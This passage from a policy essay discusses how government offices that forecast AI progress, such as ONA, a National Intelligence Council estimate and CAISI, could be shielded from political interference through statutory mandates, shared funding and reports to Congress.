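| Funding outside the yearly budget | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws on the Federal Reserve | In February 2025 its acting director declined the next payment |
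| Reports owed to Congress | Weapons-testing office | Congress had grounds to object, but only after the cuts |
| Several customers who need the work | Congressional Budget Office | The office survived repeated changes of majority |
| Placement outside government | Institute for Defense Analyses | The Pentagon ended all its work for the testing office |

Separate funding protects an office from Congress but not from its own director. A long term for the director helps most when the person who would like to dismiss the director cannot legally do so. That favors an office under Congress, such as GAO, but it would have no authority over the agencies whose secrets and company data it would need.

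Placing analysts outside government worked less well than supporters of the idea might expect. The Institute for Defense Analyses had analyzed weapons tests for decades when Hegseth's memo set a seven-day deadline for ending contractors' support for the testing office, an outcome the institute's leaders had thought unlikely. Because the institute also managed the office's data, government staff lost access to it for about two months. An agency that hires outside forecasters should keep copies of their data and models.

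Reports owed to Congress are more useful than they first appear. They did not protect the testing office's staff, but they helped members of both parties understand what the office did and why they should object. An office seems best protected when several customers need its work for their own decisions. The National Intelligence Council has many readers and survived the loss of its leaders, but those readers could not save the two officials' jobs.

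### What a founder could choose for each home

Congress could write the Pentagon's ONA into law and, drawing on the testing office's experience, set a minimum number of analysts. GAO has raised the question of whether the testing office's director has enough authority over staffing. The law could settle this for ONA by letting its director choose the staff. The director would send the same assessment to the defense secretary and the armed services committees, so a secretary who disliked it could not shelve it.

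A law could require the intelligence community to issue an AGI estimate on a fixed date each year. A Director of National Intelligence who disagreed could attach a reply but could not withhold the estimate. The director could dismiss the council's leaders, but most of the drafters would still work for other agencies and could write the next estimate.

A required role in export decisions would protect CAISI best. Congress could require the commerce secretary to obtain a written assessment from CAISI before approving large sales of AI chips to China or restricting an American model. In an emergency, the secretary could act first and get the assessment within 30 days. The law would have to cover letters as well as licenses, or officials could avoid the requirement by using a letter instead. It would also need to protect the forecasters' independence, because a secretary who had already decided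 would have a reason to press them for an assessment that supported the decision.

The judgments of assessors at a weapons laboratory could have the same protection as its director's yearly judgment on nuclear weapons. Several departments could share the cost, so that no one department could end the work by canceling its contract. Each contract could require a year's notice of cancellation, enough time to finish a forecast and transfer the data.

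A new body created by executive order would need a law before the next president took office. Until then, borrowed analysts would offer some protection, because they could return to their own agencies if the body closed. The founder could also deposit every forecast with GAO's technology team, which would score each one when it came due. If a president closed the body in 2029, Congress could still find out in 2030 whether its forecasts about AI research had been right.
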